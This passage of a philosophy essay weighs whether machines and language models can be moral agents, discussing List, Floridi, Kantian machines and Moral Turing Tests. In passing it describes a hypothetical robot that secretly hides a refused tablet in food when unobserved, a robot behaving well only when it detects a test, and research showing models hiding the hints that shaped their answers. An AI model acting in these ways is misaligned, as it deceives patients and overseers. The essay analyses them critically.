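One objection is that the last row offers two possibilities only because it leaves something out. Suppose a man is sitting in a room and doesn't know the door is locked. If we describe him without mentioning the lock, he seems able to stay or leave, but he can't leave. List could reply that any good description of the man's options includes the lock, because it would stop him even if he decided to go. The state of his neurons doesn't stop him from doing what he decides, because it is part of his deciding. The distinction is reasonable, but an incompatibilist will say that the man also needs to be able to *decide*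 to go.

Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues from List's own assumptions that physical determinism does rule out alternatives at the level of the agent. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an example, the "atomic slit case", to argue that physical facts are relevant to what an agent can do. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is consistent but don't think it establishes his philosophical conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, agents have no power over the laws that connect their physical states to their psychological ones, so it is unclear how they could have power over the results.

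The encyclopedia also raises a problem about luck. If the same beliefs and desires can lead a person either to steal or not to steal, depending on physical details, it seems to be luck when she doesn't. Jeppsson, reviewing an attempt to repair List's theory, gives a milder example in which she has decided to take up jogging and is about to put on her shoes when a random event in her mind makes her watch Netflix instead. She has no idea why. Two futures were possible, but she didn't control which one happened.

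List's own example shows how hard this problem is to avoid. He dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink at every restaurant. His friends can predict this, but he says the choice is still up to him. If his beliefs and desires settle what he will order, he has only one possible future at the level of the agent too. If they don't, he might order wine one evening for no reason. He could reply that wine is an alternative because it is on the menu and he would get it if he asked. That is sensible, but close to the classical analysis that failed in Danielle's case.

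List suggests that he and Floridi may have more in common than it seems, since Floridi's "non-deterministic" could mean non-deterministic at the relevant level. This would help Floridi with the seed, but List also requires beliefs and desires, so Floridi can't use List's theory to show that robots are free and still say that they need no intentional states. Deborah Johnson thinks an intending to act must come from a freedom that computers lack, so she would probably say that List has explained only how intentions cause actions.

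### Whether a language model chooses its words

List's argument leaves room for a language model to have free will. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that present models don't have it:

1. To be morally responsible, an agent must be able to commit itself to what it does and answer for it.
2. This requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own.
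3. Agency of this kind is the free will that moral responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard an action as their own.
5. So we can't properly hold them morally responsible.

Keshet's title refers to how these models write. A model produces one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It first calculates a probability for every possible next token, and then a separate step picks one. Suppose a nurse asks whether to wake a patient for his tablet, and the model gives "wait" a probability of 60%, "wake" 30% and "ask" 10%. There are several ways to pick:

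- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so the answer is "wait".
- Plain sampling picks at random with these probabilities, so the answer is "wake" three times in ten.
- Top-k sampling considers only the likeliest few. If it considers two, "ask" can't come up.
- A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less equal. At a temperature of 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

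A developer can therefore change how often the model answers "wake" without changing anything it has computed about the patient. Keshet rightly concludes that randomness adds "indeterminacy, not authorship", and the same applies to the robot's random numbers.

But it doesn't follow that the model makes no choices. Greedy decoding has no random step, and the model still answers "wait". If anything in the system counts as choosing, it is the calculation that made "wait" more likely than "wake", perhaps because the nurse had mentioned that the patient slept badly. Keshet therefore has to show that this calculation isn't a response to reasons.

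Keshet argues that a language model doesn't respond to reasons because it learns to predict the next token in human-written text, and this training rewards statistical fit rather than truth or understanding. But a process can produce traits that it doesn't directly reward. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, yet it produced people who form beliefs about things unrelated to reproduction, such as train times. Keshet's account also omits the reinforcement learning that developers now usually add, in which a model generates answers and an algorithm adjusts the model according to how well they score. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that such a model has only learned to imitate text, though this further training doesn't prove that it responds to reasons.

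Keshet makes the better point that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either answer as binding. If a nurse did this, we could remind her of what she said before and hold her to it, but we can't do that with a chatbot that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

But engineers can give a chatbot a memory, and it may then notice the contradiction and withdraw one of its answers. Keshet would say it was only producing the words of a withdrawal, because the words would mean nothing to it. The argument then depends on intrinsic intentionality, not on sampling. List would ask which explanation works better. "It sampled from a probability distribution" is true of every answer a model gives, so it doesn't explain why the model told this nurse to wait.

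### Robots and manipulated people

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot everything Keshet asks for, as well as consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They think the robot might still not be responsible for its actions, because of where its values came from.

They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works all day too, and when she reflects on her life, she approves of it as fully as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although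 nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a programmed robot is more like Beth:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if the values behind it are its own.
2. Its values are not its own if it can't get rid of them and didn't arrange for this itself.
3. A robot must start with some goal from its makers, such as a reward to maximise, or it would do nothing and learn nothing.
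4. It can't get rid of that goal.
5. So it isn't responsible for actions that come from that goal.

It doesn't help that the robot can learn, because its original goal guides what it learns.

People don't choose their genes or their upbringing either, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it matters how something shaped us, not just that it did. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to feel uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do this.

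The mercenary is more like the robot than Hakli and Mäkelä suggest. He changed his mind because killing made him uneasy, and he didn't choose to react that way. People also seem to have some desires they can't get rid of, such as the desire to avoid severe pain. Hakli and Mäkelä say that values can be compelled even if no person put them there, so it doesn't matter that evolution gave us these desires and engineers gave the robot its goals. If one unchosen goal is enough to remove responsibility, people aren't responsible for much either.

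Beth's case also differs from a new robot's because the brainwashers wronged her by destroying values she already had, and a new robot has none. Mele extends his view to an agent whom a devil creates with its values already in place, but it is much less obvious that this agent isn't responsible, especially if it could later revise most of its values.

The third and fourth steps are also weaker than they look. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a score that the training process uses to adjust the system, so the trained system doesn't necessarily want the reward. MENACE ends up playing well because somebody moves its beads after each game, but nothing in the matchboxes represents winning. To find out what a trained robot is aiming at, and whether it could stop, engineers would have to examine the robot as well as the reward they used.

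Hakli and Mäkelä are right that history can matter. If the care robot's manufacturer had secretly programmed it to favour an expensive drug, and it couldn't question this, we should blame the manufacturer. But the important fact seems to be that the robot couldn't question the goal, not that somebody gave it one. The nurse also got her honesty from someone else, her grandmother, but she can ask whether her grandmother was right.

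A hospital might not want a robot that can question everything, since it would presumably want the rule against poisoning patients to be permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that being unable to act otherwise matters only for blame. If a person is so good that she can't bring herself to do wrong, we can still praise her, because being able to act worse wouldn't make her any freer. But it is unfair to blame someone who can't see or act on the reasons against what he is doing. On Wolf's view, a robot that understood why poisoning is wrong could deserve praise for its care even if it could never poison anyone. We couldn't fairly blame a robot for committing a wrong that its design made it unable to recognise.

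### What the public believes

List mentions a 2024 study by Astobiza of people's beliefs about free will in machines, and says that these beliefs suggest a broadly negative answer. A survey like this can't settle the question, because what people believe about robots doesn't change how much control the care robot has over its arm. People who said that machines lack free will may also have meant different things, such as that machines feel nothing or that they only follow instructions.

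Surveys are more useful for finding out what people mean by "free will". Carstensen and colleagues (2025), whom List also cites, report that dualists and physicalists agree that free will is incompatible with determinism. Most professional philosophers think the two are compatible. So if an ordinary person and a philosopher both say the care robot has no free will, the ordinary person may mean that its program is deterministic, and the philosopher may mean that it doesn't want anything.

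## Whether conduct can show that a robot is moral, and whether machines can imagine and universalise

People who doubt that machines have free will may still like the moral advice that machines give. Johnson and Axinn would not count this in a machine's favour, because they hold that no behavioural test can fully judge morality. They also think that a robot can only copy people or follow instructions, so it cannot go through the process that morality requires. These claims are independent, because a machine might go through the right process even if no test could prove that it had.

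### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a behavioural test in which a judge exchanges typed messages about moral questions with a human and a machine, without knowing which is which. The machine is a moral agent by this criterion if judges can't identify it "at above chance accuracy", as quoted in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* (Chakraborty and Bhuyan, 2023). If 100 judges guessed, about 50 would be right. The machine would pass if 53 were right, but it would fail if 70 were, because luck would be a poor explanation for that result.

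Allen and his colleagues saw that this test favours good talkers. A nurse may treat her patients very well without being able to explain why, so they also described a comparative version. Judges read about what a human and a machine have done, without any details that would identify the machine, and say which behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the human, which makes the test easy to pass if the human behaves badly.

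In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn argues that passing the test is enough to show that a machine acts morally. Johnson and Axinn could accept this, since they already grant that robots can act morally. But imitating humans is an odd standard even for moral action, because a machine might fail by being too patient to seem human, or pass by lying about having had a childhood to explain its opinions.

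### What people think of machines' verdicts

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults compared explanations by people and by the language model GPT-4 of why various actions were or weren't wrong. Before they were told that a computer had written some of the explanations, participants rated GPT-4's higher in almost every respect, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. When they were then asked which ones came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were better than people expected from a human.

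In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people to read human and machine responses to moral scenarios, guess the source of each and say how far they agreed with it. These participants also preferred the models' assessments overall, but they agreed less with a response if they believed a machine had written it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human competitor, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

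None of this shows how the models reached their verdicts. A hospital leaflet may explain a drug's risks better than a tired nurse does, but the people who wrote the leaflet did the thinking. It is unclear how much of the thinking behind a language model's verdicts was done by the people whose writing it learned from.

People's preferences don't show that a verdict is right. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, discusses an online experiment in which millions of people said whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most generally favoured people of higher status over those of lower status, and the fit over the overweight. Wright thinks a car programmed to act on such preferences would be an immoral machine, because it would not respect people as equals.

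### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) explain why the process behind a verdict might matter even when the verdict is correct. They imagine a racist who joins the army because his country is fighting a just war against people he hates. He obeys every rule of war and kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. Most of us would find something morally wrong with what he was doing, and would rather send someone else.

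An autonomous weapon hates nobody, so Purves and his colleagues also compare it to a sociopathic soldier, who follows orders and doesn't regard harm to other people as a reason against anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone makes a grave decision such as whether to kill, it matters morally that they act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must either have a belief and a desire that lead to the action, or take some fact to count in favour of it.
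3. Machines can do neither.
4. So a machine can't act for the right reasons, even if it always does the right thing.

The third step raises a dispute we have already met, since List and Semler think a machine could have beliefs and desires. The first step is plausible, but how much it matters depends on the alternatives. If an indifferent machine would kill fewer bystanders than well-meaning soldiers would, many people would choose the machine and regret only that nobody in the process cared.

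### Changing the facts of the case

The racist soldier and a decent soldier behave alike in this war but would behave differently in some others. If the enemy belonged to a different ethnic group, the racist might lose interest in fighting. If his superiors stopped watching, he might start shooting prisoners. So we can learn little about someone's reasons from a single action, but we can learn more by changing the facts one at a time.

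We could test the care robot in the same way. Suppose a patient refuses her tablet and the robot accepts her refusal. It might be responding to her right to refuse, or it might only be trying to avoid complaints.

| Change to the case | Robot that responds to the patient's right to refuse | Robot that avoids complaints |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Accepts the refusal | Accepts the refusal |
| She is too confused to know what the tablet is | Asks a nurse | Accepts the refusal |
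| Nobody would ever find out | Accepts the refusal | Hides the tablet in her pudding |
| She is rude about it | Accepts the refusal | Accepts the refusal |

Using this method requires knowing which facts are morally relevant, and people disagree about that. Garcia and colleagues found that language models were more sensitive than humans to whether a harm was described as personal, as when someone pushes a victim with his own hands. This sensitivity might be a bias, or it might reflect a morally relevant difference. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people would, as the driver, steer it onto a track where it kills one person instead, but they would not push a large man off a bridge to stop it. Wright thinks both responses are rational because the large man has a legal right not to be made to die for others, which outweighs an ethical duty to rescue the five,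 whereas the driver has a legal duty not to kill the people on either track.

Some changes, such as rewording a question, clearly shouldn't affect moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so a model's advice could reverse when the question was worded the other way round. Human participants didn't do this. A chatbot with this bias might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet. The wording would then explain its advice better than any reasons it gave her.

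Changing the facts can also be more informative than asking for reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. This is a problem for tests such as *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), which has over 23,000 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 moral scenarios. *MoReBench* is much closer to what Johnson and Axinn care about than a vote on verdicts, but it grades the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be what produced the answer.

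No set of trials could be complete. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them, and a robot might likewise behave well only when it detected a test. Ned Block's table of prepared replies would also pass if it had an entry for every variation. So Johnson and Axinn are right that behavioural tests can't fully show whether something is moral. The same is true of people, but we still form reasonable opinions about a nurse's reasons by seeing what she does in different situations. If the moral process affects conduct in at least some situations, conduct is evidence of whether that process took place.

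There are also duties that depend only on conduct. According to Wright, Kant distinguished duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue. Someone who pays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit has fully met his legal obligation. Wright therefore recommends that engineers aim for "rightful machines", which respect people's legal rights whatever goes on inside the machine. Behavioural tests could in principle provide good evidence that a machine is rightful, although it might still not be moral in Johnson and Axinn's sense.

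### Powers's Kantian machine

If being moral means reasoning as Kant recommended, a machine can be moral only if it can reason that way. In his 2006 article *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Thomas Powers considers how one might turn the categorical imperative into a program. The program would take a maxim, turn it into a rule for everyone, check whether the rule is consistent, and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers distinguishes three ways to check consistency.

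The simplest test is to deduce contradictions from the maxim and a list of facts. A related paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warns that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, such as "I will give every patient a tablet and give no patient a tablet". The maxim of making false promises has no such obvious contradiction, since "everyone who needs money makes false promises" is consistent until someone adds facts about how promises work.

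Powers next suggests using commonsense reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, a nurse concludes that a drug is safe to give, then withdraws that conclusion when she learns that the patient is allergic to it. Ordinary deduction doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. Finally, moral deliberation might resemble belief revision, in which a person who learns something that conflicts with her beliefs has to decide which of them to give up. Wright considers both logics for rightful machines and suggests that belief revision may be preferable.

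### A proof that a false promise is wrong

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sets out a formal logic for such a test and uses it to prove that certain maxims are impermissible. Olson follows Christine Korsgaard, who asks what a person can will without contradiction. On her "practical" interpretation, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody acted that way. Suppose Karli wants to make Jan a false promise of repayment to get money for travelling. Olson's proof that she must not do so needs three background facts:

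- At least one other person wants money for travelling.
- A promise to repay brings in money only if the person who hears it believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then goes like this:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. Since someone else wants travel money, someone else makes a false promise.
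3. So nobody believes promises to repay.
4. So promising to repay doesn't bring in money, and this includes Karli's promise.
5. But by acting on her maxim, Karli wills that her false promise brings in money.
6. So Karli wills a contradiction, and acting on her maxim is impermissible.

The proof doesn't assume that lying is wrong. In Olson's logic, whether a maxim passes also depends on the purpose of the action. If Karli cuts Jan with a knife to get rid of a rival for a job, her maxim fails, because if everyone acted on it, other candidates would be trying to murder her too. If Karli is a surgeon who cuts Jan, with Jan's consent, to save her life, her maxim passes, because cutting still works when every surgeon does it.

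The proof's third background fact is wrong, because people don't stop believing promises as soon as one person makes a false one. If they did, Karli's own lie would be enough to stop Jan from believing her, and the contradiction would follow without the first two steps. The proof therefore doesn't depend on everyone acting as Karli does, which was supposed to be the point of the test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few". A few liars then wouldn't undermine promising, and the proof would have to show what happens when most borrowers lie. This would improve the proof, but someone would still have to supply facts about how many liars it takes before people stop lending.

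Describing the maxim is a harder problem. When Karli murders Jan, she also "destroys a collection of cells", and Olson admits that a maxim described this way might pass. Olson takes the maxims as given, and thinks describing them properly probably still requires moral judgement.

Exceptions cause a related problem. Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim because people could otherwise tailor a maxim until it passed. For example, if every nurse acted on the maxim "I will lie to patients who refuse their tablets on 29 February", trust in nurses would hardly change. But sometimes the circumstances matter, for instance if Karli made a promise because someone threatened her. Sanwoolu says in the University of Kansas account of her study that some scholars think Kant left such cases to practical judgement. She suggests that language models might approximate this judgement because their design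 makes them sensitive to context.

Olson's treatment of helping others shows that the test leaves out moral motivation. If Karli never helps anyone in order to have more leisure, her maxim fails, because if everyone did the same, nobody would help her and she would not survive. Olson concludes that she must help somebody. But because of how the logic defines obligation, the proof establishes only that she must help somebody *in order to have leisure*. A person who helped for that reason would be like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business.

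Chakraborty and Bhuyan argue against Powers that a Kantian agent must turn her own maxims into laws and choose the law over her inclinations. Powers partly answers this in the 2011 reprint of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*. He thinks it is no insult to a machine to say that it achieves only a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, since many humans may do no better. This is a fair comment on humans, but Kant would say that those humans also fail to act from duty.

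### Whether language models universalise

Language models can fill some of the gaps in these proposals, since they can describe an action in everyday words and their training text includes a lot about promises. It is less clear whether they universalise without help. Raisonne's *Do LLMs follow Kantian ethics?*, an informal blog post, reports that four advanced models mentioned Kant when asked but under pressure reasoned more like people who choose rules for their good results. This is weak evidence, but a more careful experiment has tested a closely related ability.

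In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five language-model agents share a simulated lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 are left and the lake recovers completely. If each takes 12, only 40 are left, which grow to 80. After another month like that, the lake holds 40 tonnes, which isn't enough for each agent to take 12 again. An agent could discover this by asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

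Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best sustained their shared resources in fewer than 54% of runs. When the researchers told the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the agents did significantly better.

The experiment shows that these models could use the result of universalising, but the researchers had done the universalising for them. Newer models may well work out the result unprompted. Even then, an agent might leave fish in the lake only because it wants to catch them next month. Kant's borrower acts wrongly because he makes an exception for himself, and an agent that had understood this would keep to its share even if taking more would never disadvantage it. Researchers could test for that by letting one agent take extra fish in the final month, when there is no later catch to protect and only the other agents would lose.

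### Imagining other people's futures

Marcus Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, thinks that moral machines need imagination because any moral principle has to be interpreted. He sees a problem with each of the usual ways of interpreting one. Suppose a care robot has a rule not to deceive patients, and a patient with dementia asks it every evening when her husband, who died years ago, is coming.

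If engineers define "deceive" strictly, the robot will tell her every evening that her husband is dead. If they let it interpret the word flexibly, it might decide that nothing that calms a patient counts as deception, and start lying to everyone. If it learns from the nurses, it may also pick up the lies they tell when in a hurry, and it might be much better at lying than they are. Arvan illustrates the strict approach with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a detective from a car crash and leaves a child to die because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower.

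Arvan argues that people deal with this through "mental time-travel", simulating possible pasts and futures. A good nurse might picture how the patient will feel if she hears the news again tonight, and how the patient's daughter will react if she learns that the staff have been lying. The nurse might try saying "you must miss him", and change her approach if the daughter objects. Arvan describes this as negotiation and renegotiation between people, and he thinks machines could use similar processes more reliably than we do because they have more processing power.

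Even if a machine could imagine more futures than a nurse can, it would also have to notice what matters in them. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, uses "moral sensitivity" to mean the skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant, and how. He thinks this skill can't be reduced to rules, so machines that follow fixed rules will be too rigid. Machines that learn from examples may draw the wrong lessons, because they don't share the way of life that helps people see what an example illustrates. Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence but might manage in limited areas of public morality, where they need less of this sensitivity.

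Graff's worry about learning from examples is reasonable, and the chatbots that lean towards "no" seem to illustrate it. Cheung and colleagues traced the chatbots' biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the models probably learned something their trainers never meant to teach. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't prove that no machine could learn to avoid them. Language models have learned from descriptions of a great deal of human life, and we don't yet know how much moral sensitivity they can pick up without living that life themselves.

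Imagining what someone will go through is also different from caring about it. A fraudster who phones elderly people may imagine their loneliness accurately because doing so helps him get their money. A language model could write a moving description of the widow's grief for a nurse who wanted to comfort her or for a salesman who wanted to exploit it.

If caring means giving weight to what one imagines, we can look for it in conduct. Suppose the care robot predicts that the patient will be frightened if it leaves her alone, and it stays with her even though this makes it late and lowers its performance score. If it leaves as soon as it predicts that she will be calm, and stays with other frightened patients too, it seems to stay because of her fear. Véliz would say that the robot still doesn't care, because it feels nothing when it imagines her fear. Semler would reply that it could want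 the patient to be well without feeling anything. They could agree about what the robot would do in every variation of the case, so more trials on the ward wouldn't settle their disagreement.

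## Whether there can be moral agency without responsibility

Whether or not the care robot cares about its patients, nobody would put it on trial for poisoning one. Floridi thinks this is the only objection to his theory with real strength. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent, since people don't scold the apps on their phones. The objection is roughly:

1. A moral agent is the kind of thing that can deserve praise or blame, so we could in principle put it on trial.
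2. Artificial agents are not that kind of thing.
3. So artificial agents are not moral agents.

Floridi accepts the second step, at least for machines without a mental life, and rejects the first.

### Being the source and being to blame

Floridi calls an agent accountable for a good or an evil if the agent is its source, and responsible only if the agent also has the right intentional states. He says that HAL, the computer in *2001*, is accountable for the deaths it causes, but that we could blame it only if it had a mental life. Other philosophers use "accountable" to mean open to blame, as Himma does when he says that moral agents must be conscious. Here the word has only Floridi's meaning.

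Floridi calls it a "juridical fallacy" to assume that every question about what we should do about an evil is a question about responsibility. The ward manager, for example, can trace the accident to the robot and correct the robot without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment.

This is true, but she can do the same with a faulty infusion pump, which isn't a moral agent on his account. To refute the objection's first step, he needs an example of something that is clearly a moral agent but isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame. He suggests young children, rescue dogs and Oedipus.

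### Children

Parents tell a child that it was wrong to hit her brother long before they consider her responsible for her actions. Floridi concludes that the parents already regard her as a moral agent. One could reply that they call the hitting wrong only to teach her, so that she will one day understand why it is wrong.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) answers this reply with an imaginary child, Suzie, who punches a classmate. Two adults who will never meet Suzie can agree that what she did was wrong. They can't be trying to teach her anything, so they seem to mean it literally.

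The answer works for Suzie but not for every child. Semler also describes a toddler who shares his toys only because other children will then play with him, and would stop sharing if that got him more time to play. He can act, and he is following a moral rule, but Semler doesn't count him as a moral agent because he has no idea of right and wrong. If Semler is right, Suzie is a moral agent because of what she already understands, so Floridi can't use her to show that a robot without this understanding is a moral agent too.

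Suzie may also be slightly responsible. Her teacher could reasonably be annoyed with her and make her apologise, which nobody would ask of a baby. Semler objects that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas something either can do wrong or can't. But she allows that the boundary is vague, which is what we would expect if children gradually became able to do wrong and to deserve blame at the same time.

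### Rescue dogs

Floridi says that a search-and-rescue dog isn't responsible for saving people, because the search is only a game to it, but that it is still a moral agent because it plays a main part in a moral situation. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Sullins uses a similar example, pointing out that people give moral credit for a guide dog's work to the dog as well as to its trainer.

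Suppose a rescue dog smells a sausage and runs past a buried child. Its trainer would be upset and would probably train it further, but few people would say that the dog had wronged the child, as we would say of a human rescuer who stopped for lunch instead of digging. The dog can be the source of a good or bad result, but it doesn't seem able to do right or wrong. Floridi and his opponents disagree about whether a moral agent must be able to do that. Anyone who doubts that the robot is a moral agent can doubt that the dog is one for the same reason.

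Even if the dog were a moral agent, that wouldn't show that a robot without intentional states could be one. Dogs presumably have beliefs and desires, so the example would show at most that a moral agent doesn't need moral concepts.

### Oedipus

Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. Floridi says he was the only source of these evils but wasn't responsible for them, and that this tension is part of what makes the story tragic.

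The Oedipus case is a convincing example of an evil action without responsibility, but, as Semler notes, Oedipus plausibly has the capacity for responsibility. We could certainly put him on trial, and a court that excused him for killing his father might still convict him of killing a stranger, since in Sophocles' play he knew he was killing a man in a quarrel on the road.

Floridi himself distinguishes two reasons for not holding something responsible. Holding it responsible may be unfair, because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense, because the thing isn't of a kind we can hold responsible. He says the objection to artificial agents is that blaming them makes no sense. But blaming Oedipus for killing his father does make sense and is only unfair, so the example doesn't refute the first step of the objection.

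### What makes the robot different from a river

Floridi says we should re-engineer artificial agents that cause evil so that they stop causing it, and that this doesn't punish them any more than building higher banks punishes a river that floods. But he doesn't suggest that the river is a moral agent, even though its floods can drown people. So something other than the harm and our response to it must make a robot a moral agent.

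He would say that the river isn't an agent, but his three criteria don't obviously exclude it. Suppose we watch a river for a century and record the rainfall, the river's course and which fields flood.

- The river is interactive, because rain fills it and it floods the fields.
- It appears autonomous, because its bends creep across the valley even when the rainfall stays the same.
- It appears adaptable, because one great flood cuts a new channel, and a storm that would once have flooded the north field now floods the south field.

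At this level of abstraction the river is an agent, and since it can drown people, it is a moral agent. Floridi could answer that the new channel is only a change in the river's state and that the water follows the same laws as before. But to someone who reads the care robot's code, its learning is also only a change of state under fixed rules, so this answer would exclude the robot as well as the river.

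A better distinction is that the robot's learning depends on how well it does. MENACE, the matchbox machine, loses beads because it lost the game, whereas whether a flood kills anyone has no effect on the river's later course. Floridi would then have to add goal-directed behaviour to his criteria, which he says he could easily do. The difference also matters in practice because engineers can train a robot on its mistakes but can only contain a river. His critics can accept all this and still ask why the difference is a *moral* one.

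Floridi's account of how to censure artificial agents makes that question harder to answer. He models it on how societies deal with wrongdoers, and says that people can monitor and modify the agent, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without keeping a copy. He asks whether they should censure only the agent that caused the evil or every agent of the same type. If all of them would certainly behave alike, he thinks the reasons for censuring one apply to them all.

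A hospital would be wise to follow this advice and withdraw every robot that ran the faulty software, including those that had never harmed anyone. But it would be outrageous to punish a nurse because her identical twin had poisoned a patient, even if we were sure that she would have done the same, because we punish people for what they did. The robots are withdrawn because of what they would do, so Floridi's censure is a form of prevention. This agrees with his claim that artificial agents don't deserve blame, but it makes the robot look more like the river.

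### Keeping the term for human beings

In *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020), Fritz, Brandt and colleagues think that only human beings should be called moral agents. They criticise Floridi, Deborah Johnson and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek for counting too much of what computers do as moral agency. Johnson denies that computers are moral agents, but she does treat the computer as part of a single action together with its designer and user. Fritz and colleagues prefer separate concepts for people and computers, and for the different ways each affects what happens. They argue that only this approach does justice to both human responsibility and the moral importance of what computers do.

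Brey offers such a concept, the "moral factor", which is anything that helps determine a moral outcome or how someone behaves morally. A speed bump outside a school is a moral factor because it makes people drive more safely, and so is a police officer who waves cars down. A pothole may slow traffic just as well, but Brey calls it an accidental factor because nobody put it there for that purpose, while the speed bump is an intentional one. When people and machines together cause harm, investigators can work out what each contributed, but only the people can be responsible.

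Brey's reason for not calling artefacts moral agents is practical. He thinks a good concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else important. Calling a speed bump a moral agent draws attention to its effects but hides the fact that we can't reason with it. We can argue with a reckless driver or appeal to his conscience, but we can only build, change or remove a speed bump.

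Most of Brey's argument is about theories on which even knives and bridges can be moral agents, and Floridi's theory excludes such objects. The argument has also become harder to apply since 2014, because people can now argue with a chatbot and sometimes change its answer. Brey could say that the chatbot doesn't deliberate about their arguments, but he would need to show this, and it is much less obvious for a chatbot than for a speed bump.

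Brey's terms also leave out that the care robot chose the drawer by a procedure it had partly learned for itself. Nobody intended it to give a woman the wrong drug, so in his terms it was an accidental moral factor in her illness, like oil that had leaked onto a road. Brey could add another kind of moral factor for machines that learn. His classification would then be almost the same as Floridi's, except that he would not call any machine a moral agent.

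### Two kinds of moral agent

Semler keeps the term "moral agent" but divides it into two kinds. A *deontic* moral agent can do things that are morally right or wrong. A *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame for what it does. A deontic agent needs only moral concepts and the ability to act, while a responsible agent needs all four capacities from Semler's argument about consciousness.

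One of her examples of a merely deontic agent, taken from the philosopher Michael McKenna, is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie is a man with a serious cognitive impairment who kills animals, and eventually a woman, without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done something wrong, but he doesn't understand enough for us to hold him responsible. This is a better example than Oedipus because Lennie's lack of responsibility comes from his general abilities and not from one unlucky mistake.

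Semler also has a more general argument. Suppose someone threatens Kanav and makes him steal a colleague's dog. The theft is still wrong, but we don't hold Kanav responsible for it. Semler infers that, since some wrong actions involve no responsibility, there could be an agent capable *only* of such actions. She thinks it would be odd if an action required a sophisticated ability that the agent wasn't using at the time.

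I don't find this inference convincing. A man who says "I promise" without paying attention may still have made a promise, but it doesn't follow that a parrot could make one. The man's words count as a promise because he can generally make promises, even though he was hardly using that ability when he spoke. Kanav's theft might likewise be wrong partly because he is generally a responsible person. Semler's distinction therefore depends more on cases like Lennie and Suzie than on this argument.

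The distinction supports part of Floridi's view. If it is correct, there can be moral agents that aren't responsible, so showing that robots can't deserve blame doesn't show that they can't be moral agents. But Semler's standard for moral agency is much higher than his. She points out that if causing a bad result were enough, a patch of ice would be a moral agent when someone slipped on it. She also thinks that the first three of Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, as he defines them, aren't moral agents, because they have no mental states and so can't act. Floridi's care robot would fail her test for the same reason unless it had beliefs and desires.

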